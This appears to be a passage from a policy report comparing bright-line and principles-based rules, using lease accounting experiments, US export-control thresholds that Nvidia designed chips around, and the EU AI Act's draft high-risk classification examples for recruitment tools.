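The SEC staff also thought the 1976 guidance would have had a much better reputation if accountants had still been applying it to the leases that existed when the FASB wrote it. The technology of leasing hardly changed, but companies redesigned their contracts around the percentages, and the percentages then described the new contracts badly.

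### What auditors let through

An auditor is supposed to object when a client's accounts mislead. In *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) asked 253 auditors at one large firm to describe clients they believed had tried to manage earnings, that is, to arrange the accounts to show the result managers wanted. The auditors described 515 attempts and said whether they had made the client adjust the accounts.

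The researchers called a standard precise if it used a numerical threshold or specifically allowed or prohibited the treatment in question. They called an attempt structured if the client had changed a real contract, transaction or activity, as the printing company did, and unstructured if it had only leaned on a judgment or estimate. Nelson (2002), in *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards*, gives the share of attempts that auditors made clients adjust:

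| | Unstructured | Structured | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise standard | 39 percent of 292 | 33 percent of 21 | 39 percent of 313 |
| Precise standard | 62 percent of 156 | 15 percent of 46 | 51 percent of 202 |

Precise standards helped whichever side the text supported. Many clients who made unstructured attempts under them seemed not to know the rule, and the auditor could show it to them. Clients who had built a transaction to fit the rule could show that they complied. Auditors were usually reluctant to argue that such a transaction broke the spirit of the standard, even when the standard included a warning that its criteria did not fit every circumstance. American merger law has a similar warning in Rule 801.90, but a government agency enforces that one, while an auditor has to enforce the accounting standard's warning against a paying client.

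Clients also structured 23 percent of their attempts under precise standards, compared with 7 percent under imprecise ones. But auditors stopped a larger share of all attempts under precise standards. The survey suggests that a bright line works well against careless or ill-informed firms and badly against firms with good advisers.

These are auditors' recollections, from a single firm, of attempts they noticed. With only 21 structured attempts under imprecise standards, the difference between 33 and 15 percent could be chance, but the difference between 62 and 15 percent is much too large to be. The study can't show how many attempts each kind of standard provoked, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed or were forgotten.

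### Finance chiefs under each kind of standard

*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments in which chief financial officers made a reporting decision under either a more precise or a less precise standard. Those with the less precise standard were less likely to report aggressively, meaning in the way that suited the company, and they agreed with one another more.

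The second result fits John and Valerie Braithwaite's finding that nursing home inspectors could apply broad standards consistently, though many would expect vague words to produce scattered answers. But people can agree on an inaccurate answer. If a vague standard makes everyone nervous, everyone may choose the cautious answer, including those whose transactions did not call for it.

The researchers also varied the strength of the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts. A strong committee made the finance chiefs less aggressive under the precise standard but had no effect under the imprecise one. Internal oversight seems to matter more where a company can comply with the letter of a rule and defeat its purpose.

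Earlier experiments mostly found the opposite. Nelson's review describes a fairly large literature in which auditors let clients report more aggressively when the standard was vaguer. In one study, audit partners were more likely to accept an accounting treatment that raised a client's income if the standard left room for argument. Nelson attributes this pattern to incentives, since most of these studies gave people reasons to favour the client. When researchers raised the risk of a lawsuit, auditors read the same vague words more conservatively. A vague threshold leaves people free to follow their incentives, so its effect depends on what those incentives are. Under a precise standard, a company that has structured its transaction carefully has less reason to fear a penalty.

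That may explain why finance chiefs and auditors behaved differently, although it's a guess, since no single experiment compared the two groups. *Does the Change to Principles-Based Accounting Increase Juror Assessments of Auditor Liability?* (Sennetti, Becker and Lawrence, 2011) found that jurors judged auditors more harshly if they had relied on a principles-based standard. The jurors knew that the client had later lost money, and this hindsight influenced them. An auditor who made a reasonable call under a vague standard may therefore still be blamed, and has no numerical threshold to cite in defence.

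Numbers do not always make judgments more uniform, either. American companies have to record a likely loss, such as damages in a lawsuit, if it is "probable", and experiments found that audit managers understood that word quite differently. Replacing it with a percentage might not fix this. Of three studies in Nelson's review that compared auditors' risk judgments in numbers and in phrases, one found more agreement with numbers and two found more with phrases. An accountant can calculate the present value of rent but has to estimate the chance of losing a lawsuit, and writing "70 percent" in the standard doesn't improve that estimate.

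### Readers copy the example

Nelson suggested in 2002 that standard-setters could discourage structuring by basing their guidance more on examples and less on bright lines. In *Accounting Standards, Implementation Guidance, and Example-Based Reasoning*, Clor-Proell and Nelson (2007) tested how examples affect their readers.

An affirmative example shows a case that qualifies for a particular accounting treatment, and a counterexample shows one that does not. Drawing on earlier work in psychology, Clor-Proell and Nelson predicted that people would tend to give their own case the same answer as the example. They ran two experiments in which participants judged whether an item should be recognised in the income statement, the part of the accounts that shows profit. The first used business school students and varied the type of example. As predicted, affirmative examples made participants more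 likely to favour the treatment, and counterexamples made them less likely to. They call this example-based reasoning.

Suppose, for example, that a standard lets a seller record a sale once the buyer has "substantially accepted" the goods. In the affirmative example, the buyer has tested a machine, signed for it and paid in full. In the counterexample, the buyer has not opened the crate and can return the machine for any reason. Now suppose a seller's customer has tested the machine and paid half, but has not signed for it and can return it if it breaks down within a month. Someone who has read only the affirmative example will probably notice the test and the payment, while someone who has read only the counterexample will probably notice the right of return. They may therefore reach opposite answers from the same standard and facts.

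If the drafters had allowed the sale on weak facts, such as a successful test and no payment at all, the seller could reasonably infer that the threshold was low. But the seller can infer almost nothing about the threshold from an easy example, because a strict drafter and a lenient one would decide it the same way. It is a mistake to assume that a case is at least as strong as the example because it shares some of the same facts. The battery warehouse law covers six tonnes beside a school, but that does not settle whether it covers two tonnes beside an office.

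The experiments suggest that a regulator's choice of worked examples can shift the threshold for who a law covers, even if the law's wording stays the same. If the regulator publishes only in-scope examples, firms near the threshold will tend to conclude that they are covered, and some will take on duties the legislature did not intend for them. If it publishes only out-of-scope examples, more of these firms will conclude that they are not covered. Most of the Article 29 Working Party's examples for "large scale" data processing were in scope, so on this evidence a nine-doctor clinic would be somewhat too inclined to conclude that its processing is large scale. A regulator might choose this bias deliberately if it would rather cover too many firms than too few, but it should know that its examples have this effect.

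Publishing both in-scope and out-of-scope examples should reduce bias in either direction among readers who want the right answer, but it helps less with a firm that hopes to escape the law and will study the out-of-scope examples first. In one experiment from Nelson's review, auditors generally followed precedents that all pointed the same way, but tended to let clients report more aggressively when the precedents were mixed. In another, experienced tax preparers were more likely than students to choose a precedent that matched the client's situation poorly if it supported the client.

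### Telling readers which facts matter

One remedy is to state which facts count most. In the invented sales standard, the drafters could add that a right to return the goods matters more than how much the buyer has paid. Capps, Koonce and White (2017), in *Example-Based Reasoning and Fact-Weighting Guidance in Accounting Standards*, tested this kind of guidance. The guidance reduced people's tendency to favour the treatment in the example but did not remove it, and participants were not fully aware of how it had affected them. A conference abstract, *Fact-Weighting Guidance and the Biasing Effect of Examples in Accounting Standards*, reports that people moved in the direction the guidance indicated but still gave too much weight to facts that resembled the example. The abstract probably reports an earlier version of the same work, so it shouldn't count as a replication.

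This strengthens the case for giving reasons with examples, although readers seem to follow such directions imperfectly. Contrasting pairs, like the two NET-FIRM examples, might help more, because the reader can't copy one answer without noticing the other. None of these experiments tested such pairs, or whether a company is in scope of a law, a question that a firm would normally put to several people, including lawyers. Nelson remarks that experiments in general are good at showing the direction of an effect but need care when applied to practice. Examples probably sway readers outside the laboratory too, but these experiments don't justify putting a percentage on the effect.

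### Most leases go on the balance sheet

The SEC staff recommended in 2005 that the FASB reconsider lease accounting, preferably with the International Accounting Standards Board, and expected strong resistance from companies used to designing leases around the tests. The FASB responded in February 2006, according to IAS Plus' *FASB response to SEC on off-balance-sheet items* (2006). The boards were still revising their proposals in September 2013. That month, the Equipment Leasing and Finance Association, or ELFA (2013), told them it could not support the latest version because it would add cost and complexity without significantly improving accounts.

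Both boards issued final standards in early 2016, and listed companies began applying them in 2019, some 14 years after the SEC report. Lessees now record an asset and a debt for nearly every lease. The printing company would report about $890,000 of debt at the lower rent and $901,000 at the higher one, so a small difference in rent makes only a small difference in reported debt. The change removed most of the reward for keeping a lease at 89 percent, because much less now depends on the 90 percent test.

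The standards still include a bright line, which lets a lessee keep a lease off the balance sheet if it lasts 12 months or less. A company might try to use this by signing for one year and renewing six times. To prevent this, the standards add a vague threshold, counting any renewal that the lessee is "reasonably certain" to choose as part of the lease's length.

Lessees no longer have to sort leases into two kinds under the international standard. They still do under the American one, but the classification now mainly affects when they record the expense. If the printing company's lease at the lower rent were a finance lease (the new name for a capital lease), the company would record an expense of about $198,000 in the first year and $140,000 in the last. If it were an operating lease, the company would record $171,000 every year.

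To sort them, the FASB replaced its percentages with words close to the old international ones, "major part" of the asset's life and "substantially all" of its value. It added in its implementation guidance that one reasonable approach is to read these as 75 percent or more and 90 percent or more, so an American accountant can still use the old numbers. A company may adopt another reading if it can persuade its auditor that the reading is reasonable.

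## US export controls on AI chips: products designed to a number

A chipmaker can avoid export controls by changing its product, much as the printing company in the lease example could keep debt off its balance sheet by trimming its rent. Since October 2022 the United States has used numerical performance limits to decide which AI chips need a licence for export to China. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, twice designed products that fell just outside the limits, and each time the government moved to control them.

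The regulator is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS explained that China was using advanced computing to modernise its military, design weapons and monitor its citizens. BIS would review most licence applications under a presumption of denial, so for most purposes Nvidia could not sell chips covered by the controls in China.

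### The A100 and the A800

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both of two limits, one of which was a processing performance score of 4,800. Exporters calculated this score by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip could perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. In BIS's examples, a chip scores 4,800 if it performs 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The score measures a chip's speed, whereas the training compute thresholds in AI laws are based on the total number of operations used to train a model.

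The other limit was 600 gigabytes per second for data transfer between the chip and other chips, excluding memory. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links can leave fast chips idle.

Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. In November 2022, a month after BIS published them, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers a variant called the A800. These are the figures from Nvidia's specifications:

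| | 2022 limit | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing performance | 4,800 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Chip-to-chip bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| Licence needed for China | | yes | no |

Nvidia changed only the bandwidth. In early 2023 it made the H800 the same way, by cutting the bandwidth of its next chip, the H100, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's test and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher bandwidth, so exporting the A800 without a licence would have broken the rule if customers could have restored the missing bandwidth with software. So would exporting an A100 with an A800 label. Selling a chip that really was below the limit was lawful, much as pricing a merger just below the reporting threshold is lawful if the price is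 real.

### A number that was hard to calculate

Nvidia could tell from the limits whether the A800 was covered, but other companies had trouble with the calculation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 comments on the 2022 controls and answered them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). One commenter pointed out that the rule did not define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition. Another warned that smaller companies would either not know whether they were complying or restrict legitimate exports to be safe. BIS rejected the claim that only a few experts could understand the rule, but agreed that the calculation was ambiguous.

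The definition of bit length could determine whether a chip exceeded the limit. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, half of them multiplications of 8-bit numbers and half additions that produce 16-bit results. The 2022 rule used the bit length of the longest input or output, so the chip scored 400 × 16 = 6,400. The 2023 rule uses only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied, so the same chip scores 400 × 8 = 3,200. Its score fell from above 4,800 to below it, although the limit stayed the same.

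BIS and its technical advisers considered writing a practitioner's guide but decided to simplify the calculation instead. Some confusion remained. BIS said in its replies to comments that it had kept the bandwidth test, but the new legal text does not contain one. The National Law Review (2023) correctly reported that BIS had removed the test.

### What BIS changed in October 2023

BIS wrote that it had learned of additional chips that could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. After BIS dropped the bandwidth test, the A800 and H800 needed a licence because their processing performance was above 4,800.

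BIS also added a measure called performance density to prevent another workaround, in which a customer buys many smaller chips that together match a restricted one. The two formulas are:

- Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length. The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations.
- Performance density = TPP ÷ the area, in square millimetres, of the processing silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors.

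The A100 can perform 156 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. Its silicon measures 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0.

Suppose a company divides an 800-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 6,400 into four equal chips. Each has a TPP of 1,600, but its density is still 8. Under the new rule, a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 is in the most restricted class, so all four still need a licence. If the company divides the chip into five, each has a TPP of 1,280 and falls outside the density test. This workaround is still possible, but the customer has to connect more chips, which costs money and slows the system.

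BIS created a second class for less powerful data-centre chips, which exporters could send to China if they notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days. It also exempted chips with a performance score below 4,800 that their makers had not "designed or marketed" for data centres. This protected sales of gaming hardware, but it made part of a numerical test depend on a product's purpose and how its maker described it.

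### The H20 against the new limits

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes as specially designed to meet the American limits. It has a TPP of about 2,368 and a die area of about 814 square millimetres, giving a performance density of about 2.9.

| A data-centre chip was in scope if it had | H20 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | 2,368 | outside |
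| TPP of 2,400 or more and density of 1.6 or more | 2,368 and 2.9 | outside, by 32 points of TPP |
| TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 3.2 or more | 2,368 and 2.9 | outside, by 0.3 of density |

The H20 fell just over 1 percent below one limit and about 9 percent below another, the only two limits it was near, although a single product cannot establish bunching.

The H20 fell outside the rule's scope partly because of the size of its silicon. Nvidia made it from the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with much of the processing circuitry switched off, and the formula counts the whole area, including the disabled parts. A chip with the same performance on less than 740 square millimetres of silicon would have been in scope.

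Nvidia also gave the H20 a chip-to-chip bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100 and more than twice that of the H800. BIS no longer measured bandwidth, so Nvidia had no reason to reduce it. The H20 could also read from its memory faster than the H100, and neither version of the rule limited memory speed. Memory speed matters a great deal when a trained model is answering users.

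### How much weaker the chips were

The A800 and H800 exchanged data more slowly than the A100 and H100, so the 2022 rule had some effect. The size of the effect depends on how much time the chips spend communicating. Suppose a group of A100s spends 80 seconds calculating and 20 seconds exchanging results, and can't do both at once. With A800s, the exchange takes 30 seconds, so the cycle takes 110 seconds instead of 100. If the group used H100s with the same timings, switching to H800s would lengthen the exchange to 45 seconds and the cycle to 125.

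Engineers can reduce this loss by having the chips calculate and communicate at the same time. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did so when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The slower links required extra engineering work, but DeepSeek still produced a model that competed with leading American ones.

Nvidia reduced the H20's processing performance much further, to about 15 percent of the H100's, so a developer would need roughly seven H20s to match one H100. BIS had written the 2023 limits mainly with training in mind, and the H20 was far weaker than the H100 for training.

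The A800 is a fairly clear case of gaming, since BIS found that such chips could train models nearly as well as the ones it had restricted. The H20 is more doubtful. It was closer to the limits, but Nvidia got it there by removing most of the ability that BIS had set out to restrict. The chip was still useful for running models, and that use became more valuable as companies began to sell systems that do long calculations before answering.

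### How long each side took

| Chip | Public by | Action that brought it into scope | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | November 2022 | new limits, October 2023 | 11 months |
| H800 | March 2023 | new limits, October 2023 | 7 months |
| H20 | February 2024 | licence requirement, April 2025 | 14 months |

Nvidia was quicker. The A800 appeared a month after the 2022 limits, but Nvidia had more warning than that. The government had already sent notices to Nvidia and its competitor AMD in late August, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), so Nvidia had about ten weeks. Distributors were taking orders for the H20 less than four months after the 2023 limits.

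BIS took a year to revise its limits, even though it can change them without asking Congress or consulting the public first, so slow procedure doesn't explain the delay on the government's side. During that year it studied how the limits were working and consulted its technical advisers. Lord Sales's defence of strict wording in statutes relies on a legislature that can amend them, but BIS doesn't need one to change its limits. When a commenter asked for more notice, BIS defended acting quickly, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

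In October 2023, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) cited press reports that BIS would update the rules at least annually. Even with annual updates, a company that can adapt a chip in a few months could sell it for most of each year. Two months later the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip to get around a limit and it let China do AI, she would control it the very next day. The H20 went on sale soon afterwards and needed no licence for more than a year.

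### From limits to licences

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia directly, without publishing a new limit, that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its chip-to-chip bandwidth or a combination of the two. According to Nvidia, the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Becher reports that about three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. The H20's specifications had not changed, so customers could no longer use them to determine whether they would be able to buy the chip.

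In December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of a much more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, and of AMD's MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee (JD Supra (2026)). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It kept the presumption of denial for more powerful chips, and justified the change as a way to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI.

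The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so this time the government had fitted the threshold, 21,000, to existing chips. A chip below the earlier threshold of 2,400 could escape the licence requirement altogether. Exporters of chips below 21,000 still need a licence, but the government will consider their applications.

Several conditions make it hard to design another A800 for the new limit:

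- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- The exporter must explain any change to its specifications since launch.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The earlier rules relied on the highest performance that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number shipped to American customers. A company that has sold 400,000 chips at home can send at most 200,000, and one that makes a chip only for China can send none.

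The laboratory tests also require bringing foreign-made chips into the United States, and Covington expects those chips to incur a 25 percent import duty (*US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, 2026). The duty uses similar but not identical performance limits, so exporters must check their chips against those limits too.

### What decides a sale in late 2026

Performance limits still determine which chips need a licence and which applications BIS will consider on their merits. Officials decide whether to approve exports of chips that fall between those limits. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs requested for companies with Chinese ties, or about a quarter, according to a congressional committee's report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Exporters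 could not have worked out from the chips' specifications what share of their own requests would be approved.

Nvidia said its limited shipments were legal and authorised, and that review and licensing had taken more than half a year. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS pressed staff to speed up approvals. If so, an applicant's prospects depended partly on who ran BIS.

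An American licence did not guarantee a sale either. In July the head of BIS told Congress that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August, James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that China was also approving imports case by case. By 17 November Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China despite its American approvals (CBS News, *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, 2026).

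Other parts of the controls depend on the customer. Exporters need a licence to supply chips to companies headquartered in China, even if those companies use the chips elsewhere. BIS had moved this requirement into a new rule, then announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It did not confirm that the requirement still applied until it issued guidance on 31 May 2026 (Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026)). During that year, an exporter that knew a chip's exact TPP could still be unsure whether it needed a licence.

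Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, because the controls covered shipping chips but not using them remotely. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that BIS restricted this on 16 November 2026. Foreign data centres that serve companies in China and certain other countries must now identify their end users. BIS also added licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk that buyers would pass the chips on.

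## High-risk AI systems in the EU: guidance built from examples

American export controls classify chips by measured performance, but the EU AI Act classifies most AI systems by intended purpose, which nobody can measure. The provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must, among other things, assess and reduce its risks, make sure it performs accurately and allow for human oversight. Article 6 of the Act defines the high-risk class in words and requires the European Commission to publish practical examples of systems that belong in the class and others that do not.

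### Two routes into the high-risk class

Some AI systems are high-risk because they are safety components of products that certain EU safety laws regulate, or are such products themselves. This applies only if those laws require an independent body to assess the product. Software that controls a lift's emergency brake would qualify if an outside body had to certify the brake.

Other systems are high-risk because of their use. Annex III of the Act names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area it lists particular uses, such as evaluating job candidates or scoring people's creditworthiness. A use that is not on the list does not make a system high-risk under Annex III, however risky it may be.

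A provider can exempt a system with a listed use if the system does at least one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a human properly reviews them.
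- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

The reasoning is that such systems do not materially influence decisions and so pose no significant risk. The exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's work performance, health, reliability or similar qualities.

This works much like a rebuttable presumption, and ACT, a trade association for small software developers, asked the Commission to call it one in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026). But under the Digital Markets Act the Commission decides whether a company's rebuttal succeeds, whereas under the AI Act the provider decides for itself, records its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. A national authority can later overrule the provider and can fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the high-risk duties.

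### Twenty examples for recruitment

The European Commission published the examples in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026. The part on listed uses alone runs to nearly 150 pages. The guidelines will not bind courts even in their final form.

For recruitment, the draft has a list of 20 examples with three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Examples | One of them |
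|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 9 | a tool that scores and ranks applicants |
| Listed use, but exempt | 5 | a tool that schedules interviews |
| Outside the listed use | 6 | a tool that helps applicants improve their CVs |

An exempt system still needs a written assessment and an entry in the database, whereas a system outside the listed use needs neither.

The examples are less balanced in some areas. BSA (2026), a trade association for large software companies, pointed out that the draft gives only high-risk examples for water supply. Makers of harmless water software may conclude too readily that they are covered if they copy these examples, as readers did in the accounting experiments.

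The Commission gives reasons with its recruitment examples, but some lack detail. It says a tool that screens apprenticeship applications cannot be exempt "considering the nature of the tasks", which gives the provider of a slightly different tool very little guidance.

### Who decides what a job requires

The most useful pair of examples in the draft concerns two systems that write job descriptions. A recruiter gives the first system the job's tasks and required qualifications, and the system turns them into a description. The Commission treats this as a narrow procedural task, so the system is exempt. The second system receives only a general outline of the job and generates the required qualifications itself, which makes it high-risk.

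The answer depends on who sets the qualifications. The Commission explains that qualifications can strongly influence who gets the job, and that drafting them from biased data, such as past recruitment patterns, can increase discrimination. The two systems differ in little else, so a reader can see what changes the answer, as with the two versions of NET-FIRM in the American antitrust guidelines.

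Suppose a recruiter enters five qualifications for a bookkeeping job. The system proposes a sixth, a university degree, and the recruiter accepts it with one click. The provider has two arguments for an exemption:

1. A human approved the degree requirement. But the Commission states that a provider cannot exempt a system simply by adding a requirement for human involvement.
2. The system improved a list that the recruiter had already finished. But the Commission accepts only improvements that leave the position of the people affected unchanged, and a degree requirement shuts some applicants out.

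The system is therefore probably high-risk, and the draft makes this fairly clear. The draft is less helpful if the recruiter writes "several years of experience" and the system changes it to "at least five years". The provider could say that the system only made the text clearer, which the Commission allows. An applicant with four years of experience could answer that the system had set a new requirement.

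### When a search becomes a shortlist

Two other examples are similar enough to cause confusion. The Commission exempts a system that organises information from CVs into a database that recruiters can search. Another tool takes a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, searches websites and the agency's own CV database, and produces a shortlist. The Commission treats this tool as high-risk.

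Suppose a recruiter types "Spanish, five years of experience" into the exempt database and gets back 40 of 300 CVs. It is hard to say whether this is a search result or a shortlist. The Commission's explanations suggest that the answer depends on whether the system evaluates anyone. If it only finds words that applicants wrote themselves, it presents facts, and the Commission says such tools may fall outside the listed use. If it infers from an applicant's career that they have the equivalent of five years' experience, it is comparing people with the selection criteria, which is high-risk. Many search tools do some of both, for instance by putting the closest matches first.

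BSA wants the Commission to exempt tools that sort applicants by whether they have the required experience, provided that a recruiter sets the criteria beforehand and reviews the results. The draft fairly clearly suggests that these tools would not be exempt, so BSA's objection here is to where the line is drawn rather than to its clarity.

The database example also appears to contain a drafting error. The Commission describes the system as performing a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. The result is the same under either provision, but a provider that relies on the example has to record which condition it meets.

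Another gap concerns tools that match people with vacancies. Such a tool is high-risk if an employment agency uses it to suggest vacancies to jobseekers, but it is outside the listed use if jobseekers run it themselves and only they see the results, because the employer has no control over it. A job site that ranks vacancies for each visitor has features of both. If employers pay for a higher position, the Commission's reason for leaving out the jobseekers' tool no longer applies, and the site starts to resemble the targeted job advertising that the Commission treats as high-risk. If employers cannot affect the ranking, a lawyer could reasonably argue either way.

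### Labels and split systems

A system's intended purpose depends largely on what its provider writes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider could therefore try to avoid the high-risk rules by selling a tool for ranking applicants as a "document organiser". The American exemption for chips not marketed for data centres had a similar weakness.

The European Commission considers the provider's whole presentation of an AI system when deciding whether it is high-risk. A sentence in the terms of service that excludes recruitment does not keep a product out of the high-risk category if the advertisements show a manager using it to choose between candidates. The Commission would also treat a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses.

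BSA objects that this would in effect abolish the category of general-purpose systems. It argues that a customer who uses such a system to choose staff should take on the provider's duties, and it asks for examples of restrictions that would be good enough. That request seems reasonable, because a provider that wants to stay out of scope needs to see wording that works, and the draft explains only what fails.

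When a provider divides a system into parts, the Commission also assesses the combination, even if some of the parts would be exempt on their own. For example, it would assess together a module that reads CVs, another that scores them and a third that sorts the scores. This prevents providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a system, as the battery operator with two adjoining sheds hoped to do. However, BSA fears that this approach would make the developer of one component responsible for a larger system that somebody else assembled.

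### Two earlier sets of guidelines

Article 6 applies only to software that meets the Act's definition of an AI system. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on that definition distinguish AI from ordinary software partly by technique. They exclude some uses of traditional statistical methods, such as linear and logistic regression.

Suppose two banks score loan applicants. One uses logistic regression, which combines weighted facts such as income and debts into a probability, and the other uses a neural network. Credit scoring is a listed use, so the second bank's system is high-risk. The first bank could argue that its system is not AI, although a wrong score would hurt an applicant just as much. It is easier to check which technique a system uses than to judge whether the system materially influences a decision, but the technique is a poor proxy for harm. A provider could escape the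 Act by changing the method without making applicants any safer. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that, for this reason, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital rights organisation, opposes excluding systems like the first bank's from the high-risk rules.

The Commission's other guidelines, from February 2025, cover the practices that the Act prohibits, and so set the upper limit of the high-risk class. An employer may not use AI to recognise employees' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Systems that fall under this exception are high-risk. According to the draft, a system that infers emotions from how someone types uses biometric data, but one that analyses the words does not. The second system would fall outside the ban, though it might still be high-risk as a way of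 monitoring staff.

### Too broad for industry, too narrow for campaigners

ACT's response is the more favourable of the two from industry. ACT welcomes the worked examples on safety components and the exclusion of tools that only confirm a person's identity, such as face recognition that unlocks a phone. It still asks for a short decision tree and for concrete examples under each of the four exemption conditions.

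BSA calls the approach to employment "overbroad and impractical". It wants objective thresholds for "material influence" and confirmation from the Commission that tools for drafting and distributing job advertisements are neither high-risk nor subject to registration. But it praises the Commission for confirming that the list of uses is exhaustive, because this gives companies a predictable starting point.

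CDT Europe thinks several exclusions rest on too narrow a reading of the Act. For example, it would cover AI that assesses pupils during a course as well as at the end, because both can affect what pupils learn. It also argues that some examples wrongly suggest human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk class, even though people may rely too heavily on its recommendations.

The responses disagree about how human involvement should affect exemptions. ACT wants the Commission to confirm that human involvement counts in favour of an exemption if it is genuine and can change the outcome. BSA would exempt tools whose outputs need substantial human interpretation. The Commission's position lies between these views and is not easy to apply. Human involvement has no effect on whether a system has a listed use, but it can help to show that the system's task is only procedural or preparatory.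 In the ranking tool example, recruiters can override the scores, but the tool is still high-risk because the scores are the main input to their decisions.

These three organisations have strong interests, so they show which parts of the draft are contested but not how often an ordinary provider would misread it.

### A late draft and later duties

The Act required the Commission to publish the guidelines by 2 February 2026 (datalawgy, 2026, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). The Commission began consulting in June 2025 and held workshops in December, but the draft came out three and a half months after the deadline. At that point, the duties for listed uses were due to begin only 11 weeks later, on 2 August 2026. The Commission's two sets of guidelines from 2025 had left even less time, appearing in the same month that the definition and the prohibitions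 began to apply.

The comment period for the high-risk draft closed on 23 July. In September, the Commission's website still listed the text as a draft, and no report of a final version had appeared by early December. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), there is no formal timetable for adopting a final version.

Meanwhile, the EU postponed the duties themselves. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Like the guidelines, the technical standards that providers can follow to show compliance were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, explains that European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines. The first standard came out only that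 month.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only gained time. The extra 16 months for listed uses have some value if the Commission finishes the examples soon, because providers could then use them when designing their systems. But the postponement does not clarify "material influence", and it penalises companies that prepared early, because they have already incurred costs that their competitors could put off.

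The draft states that the Act covers most systems on sale before 2 August 2026 only if their design later changes significantly. BSA wants this cut-off moved to 2 December 2027 to match the new start date. A provider could then release a recruitment tool in November 2027 and avoid the duties until it significantly changed the tool's design.

The Commission can revise the examples at any time without changing the law, and it plans to collect new cases through a help desk and supervised trials. It must review the list of high-risk uses every year, and it can add or remove uses and change the exemption conditions through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that does not require the full legislative process. Updates are therefore easy in principle, but it has taken well over a year to move from the first consultation to a text that is still not final. The draft already has to address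 AI agents, which carry out linked tasks with little supervision. The Commission would assess a group of cooperating agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, but none of the 20 recruitment examples involves such a group.

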